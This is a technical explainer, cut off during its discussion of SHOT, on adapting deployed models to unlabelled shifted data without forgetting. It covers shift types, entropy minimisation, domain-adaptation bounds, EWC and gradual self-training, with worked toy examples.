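# Adapting a deployed model to unlabelled, shifted data without forgetting what it learned in training

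## The problem: changed inputs, no labels and a model worth keeping

Domain adaptation is the part of machine learning that deals with models whose inputs in use differ from their training inputs. A standard example is a driving model trained in clear weather and then used in fog. Such a model often performs semantic segmentation, which gives every pixel of a camera image a class such as road, car or person. Researchers score the result by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, they divide the number of pixels that both the model and the human annotator assign to it by the number that either assigns to it, then average over the classes.

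Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, recorded Swiss roads in fog, at night, in rain and in snow, and had annotators label every pixel they could make out in 4,006 images. HRNet, a leading segmentation network of the time, scored 80.4 on Cityscapes, a collection of clear-weather daytime street scenes. Trained on Cityscapes alone, it scored 38.4 on the fog images. Part of that drop was specific to HRNet. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, list scores from a somewhat different test protocol for the later SegFormer-B5, also trained on Cityscapes, of 69.2 in fog but only 40.3 at night.

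Training on labelled images from the new conditions closes most of the gap. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained HRNet on labelled images from both collections, it scored 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on the adverse conditions, so one set of weights can work in both kinds of weather. But annotating each image took 3.3 hours on average, and a car that has just entered a fog bank has no labels for the images it is capturing.

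Cars on public roads meet these conditions. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary by the US road-safety regulator, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's camera-only driver-assistance system FSD. In the crashes the regulator reviewed, the system failed to detect the conditions that impaired its cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, mentions glare, fog and airborne dust, and lists the nine crashes as still under investigation. Neither document discusses adaptation, but many adaptation methods, like FSD in the reviewed crashes, have to work without a timely sign that their inputs have degraded.

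An obvious response is to keep training the model on the foggy images, without labels. This can raise its accuracy in fog but reduce its accuracy in clear weather, which it will face again when the fog lifts.

### Source, target and four kinds of shift

The source domain is the distribution of the labelled data the model trained on. A target domain is a distribution of unlabelled inputs the model receives after training, and distribution shift is any difference between the two domains. The source model is the trained model before any adaptation.

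Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for its label. Their joint distribution factors in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

*Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) sorts shifts by which factor changes and which stays the same. The examples below follow Maharana and colleagues.

| Shift | Stays the same | Changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | $p(y \mid x)$ | $p(x)$ | A model trained on clear-weather driving goes into fog: same classes, different appearance |
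| Label | $p(x \mid y)$ | $p(y)$ | A diagnostic model trained on equal numbers of healthy and ill patients goes to a region where the illness is common |
| Conditional | $p(y)$ | $p(x \mid y)$ | The class "car" was mostly saloons in training and is mostly trucks in use |
| Concept | $p(x)$ | $p(y \mid x)$ | Road-surface features that meant "safe" on dry roads mean "unsafe" on wet ones |

Most work on adapting models during use assumes covariate shift, where the inputs change but $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. The right answer to any given input is then the same in both domains, so a flexible enough model can be right in both, and the task does not force it to forget. HRNet's joint training is consistent with this. Under concept or conditional shift, the same input can have different right answers in different domains, so improving in one domain may require getting worse in the other.

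Real fog probably changes $p(y \mid x)$ as well as $p(x)$. A grey patch that is almost certainly road or sky on a clear day may be a car in fog. Parts of the ACDC images were so obscured that annotators needed a clear-weather photograph of the same place, or the surrounding video, to label them. All four definitions also take the list of classes as fixed. Objects of a kind never seen in training are a separate problem, which most of this literature does not cover.

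### What each setting allows

The settings differ in which data are available and when predictions are due. Ordinary fine-tuning is impossible in all of them because it needs target labels.

Domain adaptation in its narrower sense is the least restrictive setting. The developer trains on labelled source data and unlabelled target data together, then deploys a model that no longer changes. In source-free adaptation, the developer has only the source model and a collected set of target inputs, but can go over those inputs as many times as needed before making any predictions.

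In test-time adaptation, the model has to predict on each batch of inputs as it arrives while also updating itself. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) defines a strict version in which the method gets only the trained weights and the incoming target inputs. It excludes the training data because a company may ship a model without it to save bandwidth, protect privacy or guard a commercial asset. Even with the data, reprocessing a million training images on the deployed device might take too much computation.

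Even this version assumed that the target domain doesn't change. Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) dropped that assumption in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*. In continual test-time adaptation, the data may change gradually, as when sun gives way to cloud and then rain, or abruptly, as when a car leaves a tunnel and its camera overexposes. The model gets no signal that anything has changed. Some authors also call test-time methods "source-free" because they too work without the source data. Xiao and Snoek draw a more useful distinction, in which source-free adaptation processes a whole target set before predicting, while test-time adaptation predicts as the data arrive.

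Each restriction also removes a safeguard. A developer who still has the source data can keep training on them, or at least test the model on them after every update. Without those data, the weights are the only record of what the model learned from them, as Wang and colleagues point out in *Tent*, and adaptation overwrites that record. In the continual setting, the boundaries between domains are also unmarked, so the developer doesn't know when to save a copy of the weights.

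### One threshold, two domains

An exactly solvable toy problem shows where the conflict comes from. Each input is a single number $x$ from one of two equally common classes. In the source domain, $x$ is normally distributed with unit variance in both classes, with mean −1 in the lower class and 1 in the upper. The model has one parameter, a threshold $t$, and assigns every $x$ above it to the upper class. The best threshold is 0, which misclassifies 15.9% of inputs.

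In the target domain every input arrives with 1.5 added, as if a sensor had drifted. The class means are now 0.5 and 2.5. For a domain whose class means have their midpoint at $m$, the error is

$$e(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi(m-t-1) + \Phi(t-m-1)\right]$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The first term counts lower-class inputs that land above the threshold, the second upper-class inputs that land below it. Only the distance between $t$ and $m$ matters.

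| Threshold | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (source model) | 15.9% | 34.9% |
| 0.75 | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| 1.5 (fully adapted) | 34.9% | 15.9% |
| 0 on source, 1.5 on target | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Moving the threshold to 1.5 improves performance on the target but reduces it on the source by exactly as much. A threshold halfway between the two leaves both domains worse off than necessary. In the last row, each domain has its own threshold and the trade-off disappears, so the trade-off comes from making both domains share a parameter.

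That escape also requires a way to tell which domain the input came from. The shift here is conditional by the definitions above, since $p(y)$ stays at one half and $p(x \mid y)$ changes, but $p(y \mid x)$ changes too. An input of 0.75 belongs to the upper class with probability 82% in the source domain and 18% in the target domain. If the two domains are equally frequent and the model receives only $x$, no rule can achieve an average error below 22.1%, however many parameters the model has. This is less of a problem with images. Fog is usually visible in a picture, so a large network can respond differently to foggy pictures without being told the domain.

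In the toy problem, a batch of unlabelled inputs likewise identifies the domain. The average of $x$ is 0 in the source domain and 1.5 in the target domain. Over 100 inputs that average has a standard error of about 0.14, so one batch is almost always enough to tell the domains apart, and setting the threshold at the batch average puts it close to the correct position. (Batch normalisation, which re-centres a network's internal values using batch averages, relies on much the same fact.) The rule that the upper class lies above the lower one holds in both domains, so it is domain-shared knowledge. The position of the midpoint is domain-specific knowledge, which the model can update using the unlabelled batch.

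The average of the inputs is informative only while the classes stay balanced. Suppose the inputs still come from the source domain, but 90% of them belong to the upper class. Their average is 0.8. A rule that re-centres on the average moves the threshold up to 0.8 and misclassifies 38.2% of inputs, compared with 15.9% for the unchanged source model. The best threshold for this stream is −1.10, with an error of 7.0%, so the rule moves the threshold in the wrong direction because it corrects for sensor drift when the actual change is a label shift.

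### Training signals without labels

Most methods that update weights on target inputs get their training signal from the model's own output. A pseudo-label is the model's prediction treated as the true label. The model labels the target inputs, trains on those labels, and then labels the inputs again.

This can work well in the toy problem. The source threshold of 0 splits a large target sample into two groups, and the new threshold lies midway between the two group averages, at 0.63. Repeating the step gives 1.00, then 1.22, and the sequence approaches the right threshold of 1.5, even though a third of the first pseudo-labels were wrong.

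The other common signal is prediction entropy, a measure of how undecided a prediction is. If the model gives class $c$ the probability $p_c$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Entropy minimisation updates a model's weights so that its predictions on unlabelled inputs become more confident, which lowers their entropy. With natural logarithms, an even split between two classes has entropy 0.69 and a 99-to-1 split has 0.06. The case for the method is empirical, based on tests with corrupted images in *Tent*. Wang and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy were more often correct, and that heavier corruption went with higher entropy.

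That correlation across predictions does not guarantee that lowering entropy will make predictions correct, and in the toy problem lowering it makes them worse. Suppose the model gives the upper class the probability $1/(1+e^{-2(x-t)})$, which at $t=0$ is exactly right for the source domain. Inputs close to the threshold have the highest entropy, so average entropy falls as the threshold moves to where inputs are sparse. But the two classes overlap so heavily that target inputs are densest at 1.5, where the threshold should be. Starting from 0, entropy minimisation therefore pushes the threshold down, away from 1.5, until the model assigns nearly every input to the upper class. This is a small example of collapse, which researchers later observed in full-sized networks on long streams.

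If the class means were four apart instead of two, and the model's probabilities were adjusted to match, there would be fewer inputs between the classes and the same procedure would move the threshold from 0 to 1.5. Entropy minimisation therefore assumes that the boundary between classes runs through a region with few target inputs. Without labels, we cannot tell from the entropy alone whether this assumption holds. *Tent* addresses an easier version of the problem, which is that a single prediction can always reach zero entropy by putting all its probability on the top class. Wang and colleagues rely on parameters shared across a whole batch to prevent that, but one shared threshold is evidently not enough.

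### Forgetting and error accumulation

People use "forgetting" to mean two losses, and they often blame it for a third problem. Let $A_D(\theta)$ be the accuracy of a model with weights $\theta$ on held-out labelled data from domain $D$. Let $\theta_0$ be the source model's weights and $\theta_k$ the weights after adapting to the $k$-th of $K$ target domains.

Forgetting the source is the loss on the original domain:

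$$F_S = A_S(\theta_0) - A_S(\theta_K)$$

Forgetting an earlier target is the loss on domain $i$ between the moment the model finished adapting to it and the end of the stream:

$$F_i = A_i(\theta_i) - A_i(\theta_K)$$

To measure either loss, the experimenter freezes a copy of the weights and tests it on labelled data, using the labels only for scoring. In ordinary continual learning, where each new task comes with labels, forgetting mostly means the second loss. Maharana and colleagues observe that continual test-time methods mostly aim to prevent the first, because the source model is the one somebody validated before release.

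Error accumulation makes a model less accurate on the inputs arriving now. A model that trains on a wrong pseudo-label becomes a little more likely to repeat the mistake, which then becomes the next pseudo-label. Error therefore rises over time even when the inputs have not become harder. Experimenters test for this by replaying the same sequence of domains, commonly ten times, and comparing the error on a domain such as fog in the first and tenth rounds.

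The standard score in the continual setting is accuracy on the online predictions, where each batch counts once, as it arrives, using the model's current weights. This score can completely miss forgetting. If the toy model adapts to the target at +1.5 and then to another at −1.5, and finds the best threshold immediately each time, its online error stays at 15.9%, the lowest possible, with no error accumulation. But a copy frozen at the end, with its threshold at −1.5, errs on 34.9% of source inputs and 48.9% of inputs from the first target, which are increases of 19 and 33 points due to forgetting.

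Whether forgetting matters depends on how fast the model recovers. If one batch of clear-weather images is enough to restore clear-weather accuracy, forgetting causes one bad batch per change of weather, and a user might accept that. It is a real problem if recovery takes thousands of images, the weather changes faster than the model can adapt, or the frozen copy is installed in other cars. An online score includes some of the error from forgetting when old domains return in the stream, but combines it with error from other sources. Rising error over ten rounds could come from forgetting, accumulated mistakes, or both, and only tests on frozen copies can separate them.

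### The corruption test sets

Much of the evidence on adaptation during use comes from test sets that its inventors built for another purpose. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wanted to know how well a fixed image classifier withstands everyday damage to its inputs. They took the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which fall into 1,000 classes, and applied 15 kinds of corruption by algorithm:

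- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation set, each at five levels of severity, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the set. One of the corruptions is fog, which the diamond-square algorithm generates differently for every image. CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes.

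Hendrycks and Dietterich scored a classifier on each corruption by summing its error over five severities and dividing by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. They then averaged these scores over the 15 corruptions. The division stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average, but papers on continual adaptation usually omit it and report plain error at severity 5. Hendrycks and Dietterich also asked that networks not train on the corrupted images. Test-time methods stretch this rule by updating the model's weights on those images, though without using their labels. The scores of these methods therefore measure something different from a fixed classifier's scores on the same benchmark.

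The usual continual test treats each of 15 corruptions as a target domain and presents them one after another, without signalling when the corruption changes. Each corruption has 10,000 images on CIFAR-10-C and typically 5,000 on ImageNet-C. Source models leave a lot of room for improvement. Hendrycks and Dietterich reported an error of 23.9% for ResNet-50, a widely used network, on clean ImageNet images. Maharana and colleagues report 82.0% for a ResNet-50 source model on ImageNet-C at severity 5. Their source model for CIFAR-10-C has an average error of 43.5%, but the error varies widely by corruption, with 9.3% under changed brightness, 26.0% in synthetic fog and 72.9% under impulse noise.

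Because the corruptions are synthetic, each image keeps the true label of its clean version, so an experimenter can measure error accumulation and both kinds of forgetting without paying an annotator. But the shift is rather simple. The classes never change, and every domain in the standard stream lasts equally long and arrives at full strength. Maharana and colleagues add that the order of the corruptions is fixed, so methods can exploit a regularity that they would not find in real driving.

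## Before 2020: adapting with the source data still at hand

While the training objective includes the labelled source data, an update that harms source accuracy raises the loss, and later updates correct the harm. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) described training on all the data together as the standard approach of the time. They wrote that networks trained on interleaved data from several tasks do not forget, because the training optimises the weights for all the tasks at once. With forgetting under control, researchers in domain adaptation mostly studied how accurate a model could become on the target data.

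### A bound on target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what labelled source data and unlabelled target data reveal about target error. Take a class $H$ of two-class models, such as all the thresholds in the toy problem above. Write $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ for the error rates of model $h$ on the source and the target. Then every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

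$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2} d_{H\Delta H} + \lambda$$

The divergence $d_{H\Delta H}$ measures how differently two models can behave relative to each other in the two domains:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} d_{H\Delta H} = \sup_{h,h' \in H} \left| \Pr_S[h(x) \ne h'(x)] - \Pr_T[h(x) \ne h'(x)] \right|$$

If two models disagree on 5% of source inputs and 40% of target inputs, this quantity is at least 35 percentage points. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest value of $\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T$ that any single model in $H$ achieves.

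To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the model that achieves $\lambda$. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement on the target exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Adding these up gives the bound.

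For the source model in the toy problem, with its threshold at 0, the terms are:

| Term | Data needed to estimate it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | Labelled source data | 15.9% |
| Half the divergence | Unlabelled data from both domains | 36.1% |
| Joint error $\lambda$ | Labelled data from both domains | 44.1% |

The total is 96.1%, while the true target error is 34.9%, so the bound is correct but very loose.

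To estimate the divergence, a developer labels each source input 0 and each target input 1, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier's error rate is $e$, the estimate is $2(1-2e)$. In the toy problem, the best cut between the domains is at 0.75 and misclassifies 31.9% of inputs, which gives the 36.1% in the table. The developer cannot estimate $\lambda$ in a similar way, because it includes the error on target labels, which are unavailable. Ben-David and colleagues assume $\lambda$ is small, which they find plausible for tasks such as part-of-speech tagging, where the categories depend on general properties of language and stay largely stable across kinds of text.

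With finite samples, the bound also needs a term for estimation error, which grows with the VC dimension of $H$ (the largest number of inputs that models in $H$ can label in every possible way). For a class with a VC dimension of one million, that term alone exceeds 100% until the developer has about 670 million unlabelled inputs from each domain. So for large networks, the theorem shows which quantities matter but gives no guarantee about a particular model.

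The joint error also sets a minimum for forgetting. Every model in $H$ has a combined error of at least $\lambda$, so its source error must be at least $\lambda$ minus its target error. In the toy problem, a threshold with 15.9% target error must have a source error of at least 28%, and its actual source error is 34.9%. A richer class of models can lower this minimum but may also increase the divergence.

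### Aligning the features

If a network's internal features had the same distribution in both domains, the divergence measured on those features would be zero. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a training method, DANN. A feature extractor converts each input into features. A label predictor uses the features to predict the class, and a domain classifier uses them to predict whether the input came from the source or the target. The objective is

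$$E = L_{\text{label}}(\text{source}) - \alpha\, L_{\text{domain}}(\text{source}, \text{target})$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of alignment. The extractor and label predictor minimise $E$, while the domain classifier maximises it by minimising its own loss. A "gradient reversal layer" between the extractor and the domain classifier lets ordinary gradient descent do both. It passes features forward unchanged and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so the domain classifier improves at separating the domains while the extractor makes them harder to separate.

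The loss on labelled source data stays in the training objective throughout. Ganin and colleagues tested DANN on a small example with two interlocking crescents of points, one per class. They made the target set by rotating the crescents 35 degrees and removing the labels. An ordinary network separated the source classes but misclassified some target points. DANN classified every point in both sets correctly, so adaptation did not reduce source accuracy in this case.

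But Wu, Winston and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, note that alignment methods minimise only two of the bound's three terms. The third, $\lambda$, also depends on the features, and changing them can make it worse. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, built an example in which $\lambda$ goes from the best possible value to a useless one.

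Their source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 belong to class 1. Their target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 belong to class 1. A model that assigns class 1 to everything between −0.5 and 1.5 is right on both domains, so $\lambda = 0$. Suppose the feature extractor adds 1 to source inputs and subtracts 1 from target inputs. The features are then uniform between 0 and 1 in both domains, so they are perfectly aligned. But class 1 is now the upper half of the source features and the lower half of the target features. Any model that uses these features is wrong about each value in exactly one domain, so its two error rates sum to 100%, and a model with no source error misclassifies every target input.

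An extractor that mapped each target input $x$ to $2-x$ would also have aligned the domains perfectly, but with the classes matched. Both extractors allow zero source error and zero divergence, so choosing between them requires target labels or some assumption about those labels.

The classes in that example are equally common in both domains. Zhao and colleagues treat unequal class proportions separately, and here alignment causes errors for a simpler reason. Suppose class 1 makes up 50% of the source and 90% of the target. If the features have identical distributions, so do the predictions. A model that is perfect on the source assigns class 1 to half the inputs in each domain, and therefore misclassifies at least 40% of the target. Their theorem extends the argument to imperfect alignment:

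$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\left[d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S, Z_T)\right]^2$$

Here $Y$ is the labels, $Z$ is the features, and $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The inequality applies when the label distributions differ at least as much as the feature distributions. In the 50–90 example with perfect alignment, it implies a combined error of at least 7.3%, a much lower minimum than the direct argument gives, but the conclusion is the same. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that align features and minimise source error "fundamentally flawed" when class proportions differ.

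Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on pairs of digit datasets that contain the ten digits in different proportions. Target accuracy rose within ten iterations, then declined slowly while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. This fits the theorem, although mismatched classes like those in the counterexample could produce the same curve. Either way, a developer watching only source accuracy would have kept training after target accuracy peaked.

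### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that covariate shift, where each input keeps its correct label, is not enough to make the problem solvable, even when the divergence between domains is tiny. For example, suppose numbered points lie at equal intervals along a line, with source inputs only on the odd points, all labelled 0, and target inputs only on the even points. Since the domains share no inputs, covariate shift holds whatever the target labels are. If the points are closely spaced, every interval contains almost the same share of each domain's inputs, so the divergence for thresholds is close to zero.

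The even points could all have label 0 or all have label 1, and the learning algorithm receives the same data in both cases. Whatever model it produces, the error rates under the two labellings sum to 100%. So for any algorithm, one of the two targets gives an error of at least 50% with a probability of at least one half. A similar construction shows that covariate shift and small $\lambda$ are not enough when the divergence is large. By the earlier bound, small divergence and small $\lambda$ are enough together, and also assuming covariate shift does not improve the worst-case guarantee.

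The same paper tests a popular remedy, which gives more weight to source examples that resemble target inputs. In the example, source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. Target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. The available models predict 1 below a threshold and 0 above it. Ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.7, which misclassifies only 10% of the source but predicts 0 for every target input. Reweighting emphasises the source examples above 0.9, which moves the threshold to 1 and changes every target prediction to 1. This cuts the target error from 100% to 0 if the target labels are 1, but raises it from 0 to 100% if they are 0. The data available in training are identical in both cases. The second case violates the covariate shift assumption as described, but satisfies it if the source and target points above 0.9 are interleaved.

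Stronger assumptions can still leave an impossible demand for data. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, assumed covariate shift and a very simple class of models that contains a perfect one for the target. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, a set of lecture slides, states the result for a source domain that gives every input at least half its target probability. For some such class, no algorithm can reach error $\varepsilon$ with failure probability $\delta$ if the labelled source and unlabelled target samples together number fewer than

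$$\sqrt{(1 - 2(\varepsilon + \delta))\,|X|}$$

where $|X|$ is the number of possible inputs. For black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels, with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 10%, that is about $2.6 \times 10^{38}$ images.

These are worst cases, and real images have structure that the constructions lack. Ben-David describes one useful kind of structure, in which boundaries between classes mostly run through regions with few inputs. Entropy minimisation relies on much the same assumption. If covariate shift also holds and the source covers the target's regions, a developer can give each target input the label of its nearest source example, bound the resulting error, and then train a simpler model on those labels. Unlabelled target data provably help in this setting, but the nearest-neighbour step needs the source data. The assumption also remains hard to check. *Support and Invertibility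 in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) compares domain adaptation to causal inference, which also often depends entirely on assumptions about quantities that nobody can observe.

### A penalty in place of the old data

Kirkpatrick and colleagues looked for a way to prevent forgetting without replaying old data, since the memory needed for replay grows with the number of tasks. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), assumes that the new task has labels. It trains on the new task's loss $L_B$ plus a penalty for moving each weight $\theta_i$ away from its value $\theta^*_{A,i}$ at the end of the old task:

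$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\kappa}{2} \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets the overall strength. $F_i$ is the Fisher information of the weight, an estimate of how strongly the model's predictions depend on it. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) gives the definition in its usual form:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i} \log p(y \mid x, \theta)\right)^2\right]$$

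The average is over data from the old task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that hold the weights in place, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter most to that task.

Suppose a model has two weights, both equal to 1 after the old task, with Fisher values $F_1 = 10$ and $F_2 = 0.1$. The new task's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 4)^2$, so any two weights that sum to 4 minimise it. Near its minimum, the old task's loss rises by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-1)^2$.

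| Training on the new task | $\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ | New-task loss | Rise in old-task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| No penalty | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 5.05 |
| Equal penalty of 5.05 on both weights | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Fisher penalty, $\kappa = 1$ | 1.02 | 2.80 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

The Fisher penalty beats the equal penalty on both tasks because it puts nearly all the change into the weight that the old task hardly uses. It can only do so if such a weight exists. In the one-threshold toy problem, only the threshold can change, so a penalty can only set a compromise between the source and the target.

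Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern in real networks. They made each task by choosing a new random pixel order and applying it to every image in a set of handwritten digits. Ordinary training on a second task sharply reduced accuracy on the first. An equal penalty on all weights protected the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network learned many tasks in sequence, and its error grew only modestly.

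They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, counting human-level play as 1 point per game. Without EWC, an agent never learned to play more than one game and its total stayed below 1, while agents with EWC learned several. These agents also had a module that inferred which game they were playing and a few weights reserved for each game, so the penalty was not their only protection against forgetting.

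The developer needs old-task data only once, to compute the Fisher values. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) found that 200 images gave a stable enough estimate. After that, the penalty requires only two stored numbers per weight, so researchers could bring it into test-time adaptation in 2022. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) cautions that the original derivation covers only two tasks, and that later work questioned the penalty's form for longer sequences.

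That derivation comes from Bayes' rule. What the old data imply about the weights becomes the starting point for learning from the new data:

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) + \text{constant}$$

EWC replaces the second term on the right, which is intractable for a neural network, with a quadratic function that treats each weight separately. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) later proved in *Forgetting Is Everywhere* that exact Bayesian updating does not forget, where forgetting means a loss of information in a learner's own predictions, whether or not its accuracy on any task falls. On this view, the forgetting that remains under EWC comes from the quadratic approximation.

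Exact updating does not help a standard classifier adapt to unlabelled data. The classifier models $p(y \mid x)$ but not the distribution of the inputs, so $p(D_B \mid \theta)$ is the same for all weights and the update changes nothing. To adapt, it needs an additional assumption that connects the inputs to their labels. Pseudo-label methods make such an assumption, but if the pseudo-labels are wrong, a Fisher penalty can only limit how much the model learns from them.

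### Gradual shifts and multiplying errors

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, studied a procedure that uses the source data only to train the first model. The target domain is too different for that model to label well, but the developer has unlabelled data from a series of intermediate domains. At each step, the current model assigns pseudo-labels to the next domain, and a new model trains on them. The theory makes these main assumptions:

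- The models are linear, with a weight vector of length at most $R$, which lets them keep a margin of $1/R$ between the boundary and the data.
- In every domain, some such model has a loss of at most $\alpha^*$, though it can be a different model each time.
- Within each class, inputs move by at most $\rho$ between one domain and the next, and $\rho$ is smaller than the margin.
- The class proportions never change.

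The loss runs from 0 for an input classified correctly with the full margin to 1 for an input on the wrong side of the boundary. If the current model has loss $L_t$, then with unlimited unlabelled data the next model satisfies

$$L_{t+1} \le \frac{2}{1-\rho R}\,L_t + \alpha^*$$

The factor has two sources. An input that ends up on the wrong side of the decision boundary after moving by $\rho$ must already have had a loss of at least $1-\rho R$, so at most a fraction $L_t/(1-\rho R)$ of the pseudo-labels are wrong. Those wrong labels count twice, because they can make the best available model look worse than it is and can also hide the new model's mistakes.

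If inputs move by a fifth of the margin at each step, the factor is 2.5. Ignoring $\alpha^*$, a loss of 1% could then grow to 6% after two steps, 39% after four and 98% after five. Smaller steps do not bring the factor below 2. Kumar and colleagues constructed a sequence of domains on which the loss does grow exponentially, even with unlimited data, so a better proof could not rule out exponential growth without further assumptions. Without any shift, the loss grows at most linearly with the number of steps. If each class is a round Gaussian cloud that moves slowly and the first model is nearly optimal, an idealised version of the procedure finds the best classifier at every step. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) later gave an improved analysis of gradual self-training.

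In experiments, gradual self-training did much better than its worst case. One test used handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees. Another used American high-school portraits, with gender as the label, from 1905–1935 for the source and 1969–1973 for the target. Accuracy on the target was:

| Training after the source model | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 75.3% |
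| Pseudo-labels on the target only | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Pseudo-labels on all unlabelled data together | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Pseudo-labels one domain at a time | 87.9% | 83.8% |

Ordering the data improved accuracy only when individual inputs changed gradually. In another test, each intermediate domain mixed upright digits with a growing share of digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. Gradual self-training reached 33.5% accuracy, no better than adapting directly to the target.

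Regularisation, which limits how freely a model can fit its training data, also mattered, because a model without it can fit its own pseudo-labels perfectly by staying unchanged. In a separate set of runs, removing regularisation cut accuracy on rotated digits from 83.8% to 45.8%, and more data barely narrowed the gap.

Kumar and colleagues tested the final models only on the target. Their assumptions allow the best model to change at every step, and their procedure does not use the source data after training the first model. Their theorem therefore does not bound how much accuracy the final model can lose on the source.

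## 2020 to 2022: the source data are withheld and part of the model is frozen

*Tent* gives bandwidth, privacy and commercial value as reasons why organisations often withhold their training data. *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (Liang, Hu and Feng, 2020) shows how much bandwidth can be saved by sending the model instead of the data. VisDA-C, a set of pictures of 12 kinds of object, takes up 7,885 MB, while a model trained on it takes up 173 MB.

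Methods such as DANN cannot work without the source data, because they compare source features with target features during training. But the source model still holds some information about the source features. Like DANN, a typical image classifier has a feature extractor $g$, followed by a classifier $h$ with one weight vector for each class. An image scores highly for a class when its features point the same way as the class's vector, so training on the source moves the features of each class towards that vector. After training, the vectors show roughly where the source features of each class lay, so Liang and colleagues used them as a substitute for the source data.

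### SHOT: a fixed classifier and a trainable feature extractor

Liang and colleagues' method, SHOT, freezes the classifier and trains the feature extractor on target images until the features fit the classifier. While the developer still has the source data, SHOT gives every class's weight vector the same length, so that no class scores higher just because its vector is longer. It also softens the labels by setting the training target for the correct class slightly below 1, which makes each class form a tighter cluster.

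Without source data, nobody can check directly whether the target features match the source features. Liang and colleagues asked instead what the predictions would look like if they did match. Each prediction would be confident, and together the predictions would cover all the classes. Write $p_k(x)$ for the probability the model gives class $k$ on input $x$, and $\hat p_k$ for the average of that probability over the target set. The two losses are

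$$L_{\text{ent}} = -\mathbb{E}_x \sum_k p_k(x) \log p_k(x), \qquad L_{\text{div}} = \sum_k \hat p_k \log \hat p_k$$

$L_{\text{ent}}$ is the average prediction entropy. $L_{\text{div}}$, the diversity term, is lowest when the model uses all classes equally often. Minimising their sum maximises the mutual information between inputs and predicted classes, which is how much knowing an input reduces uncertainty about the predicted class. The objective is therefore called information maximisation.

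Take two equally common classes, and suppose that one input in ten is a borderline case. Four models would score as follows:

| Predictions | $L_{\text{ent}}$ | $L_{\text{div}}$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 for the right class on every input | 0.67 | −0.69 | −0.02 |
| 99–1 for the same class on every input | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| 99–1 for the right class, 50–50 on borderline inputs | 0.12 | −0.69 | −0.57 |
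| 99–1 for the wrong class, 50–50 on borderline inputs | 0.12 | −0.69 | −0.57 |

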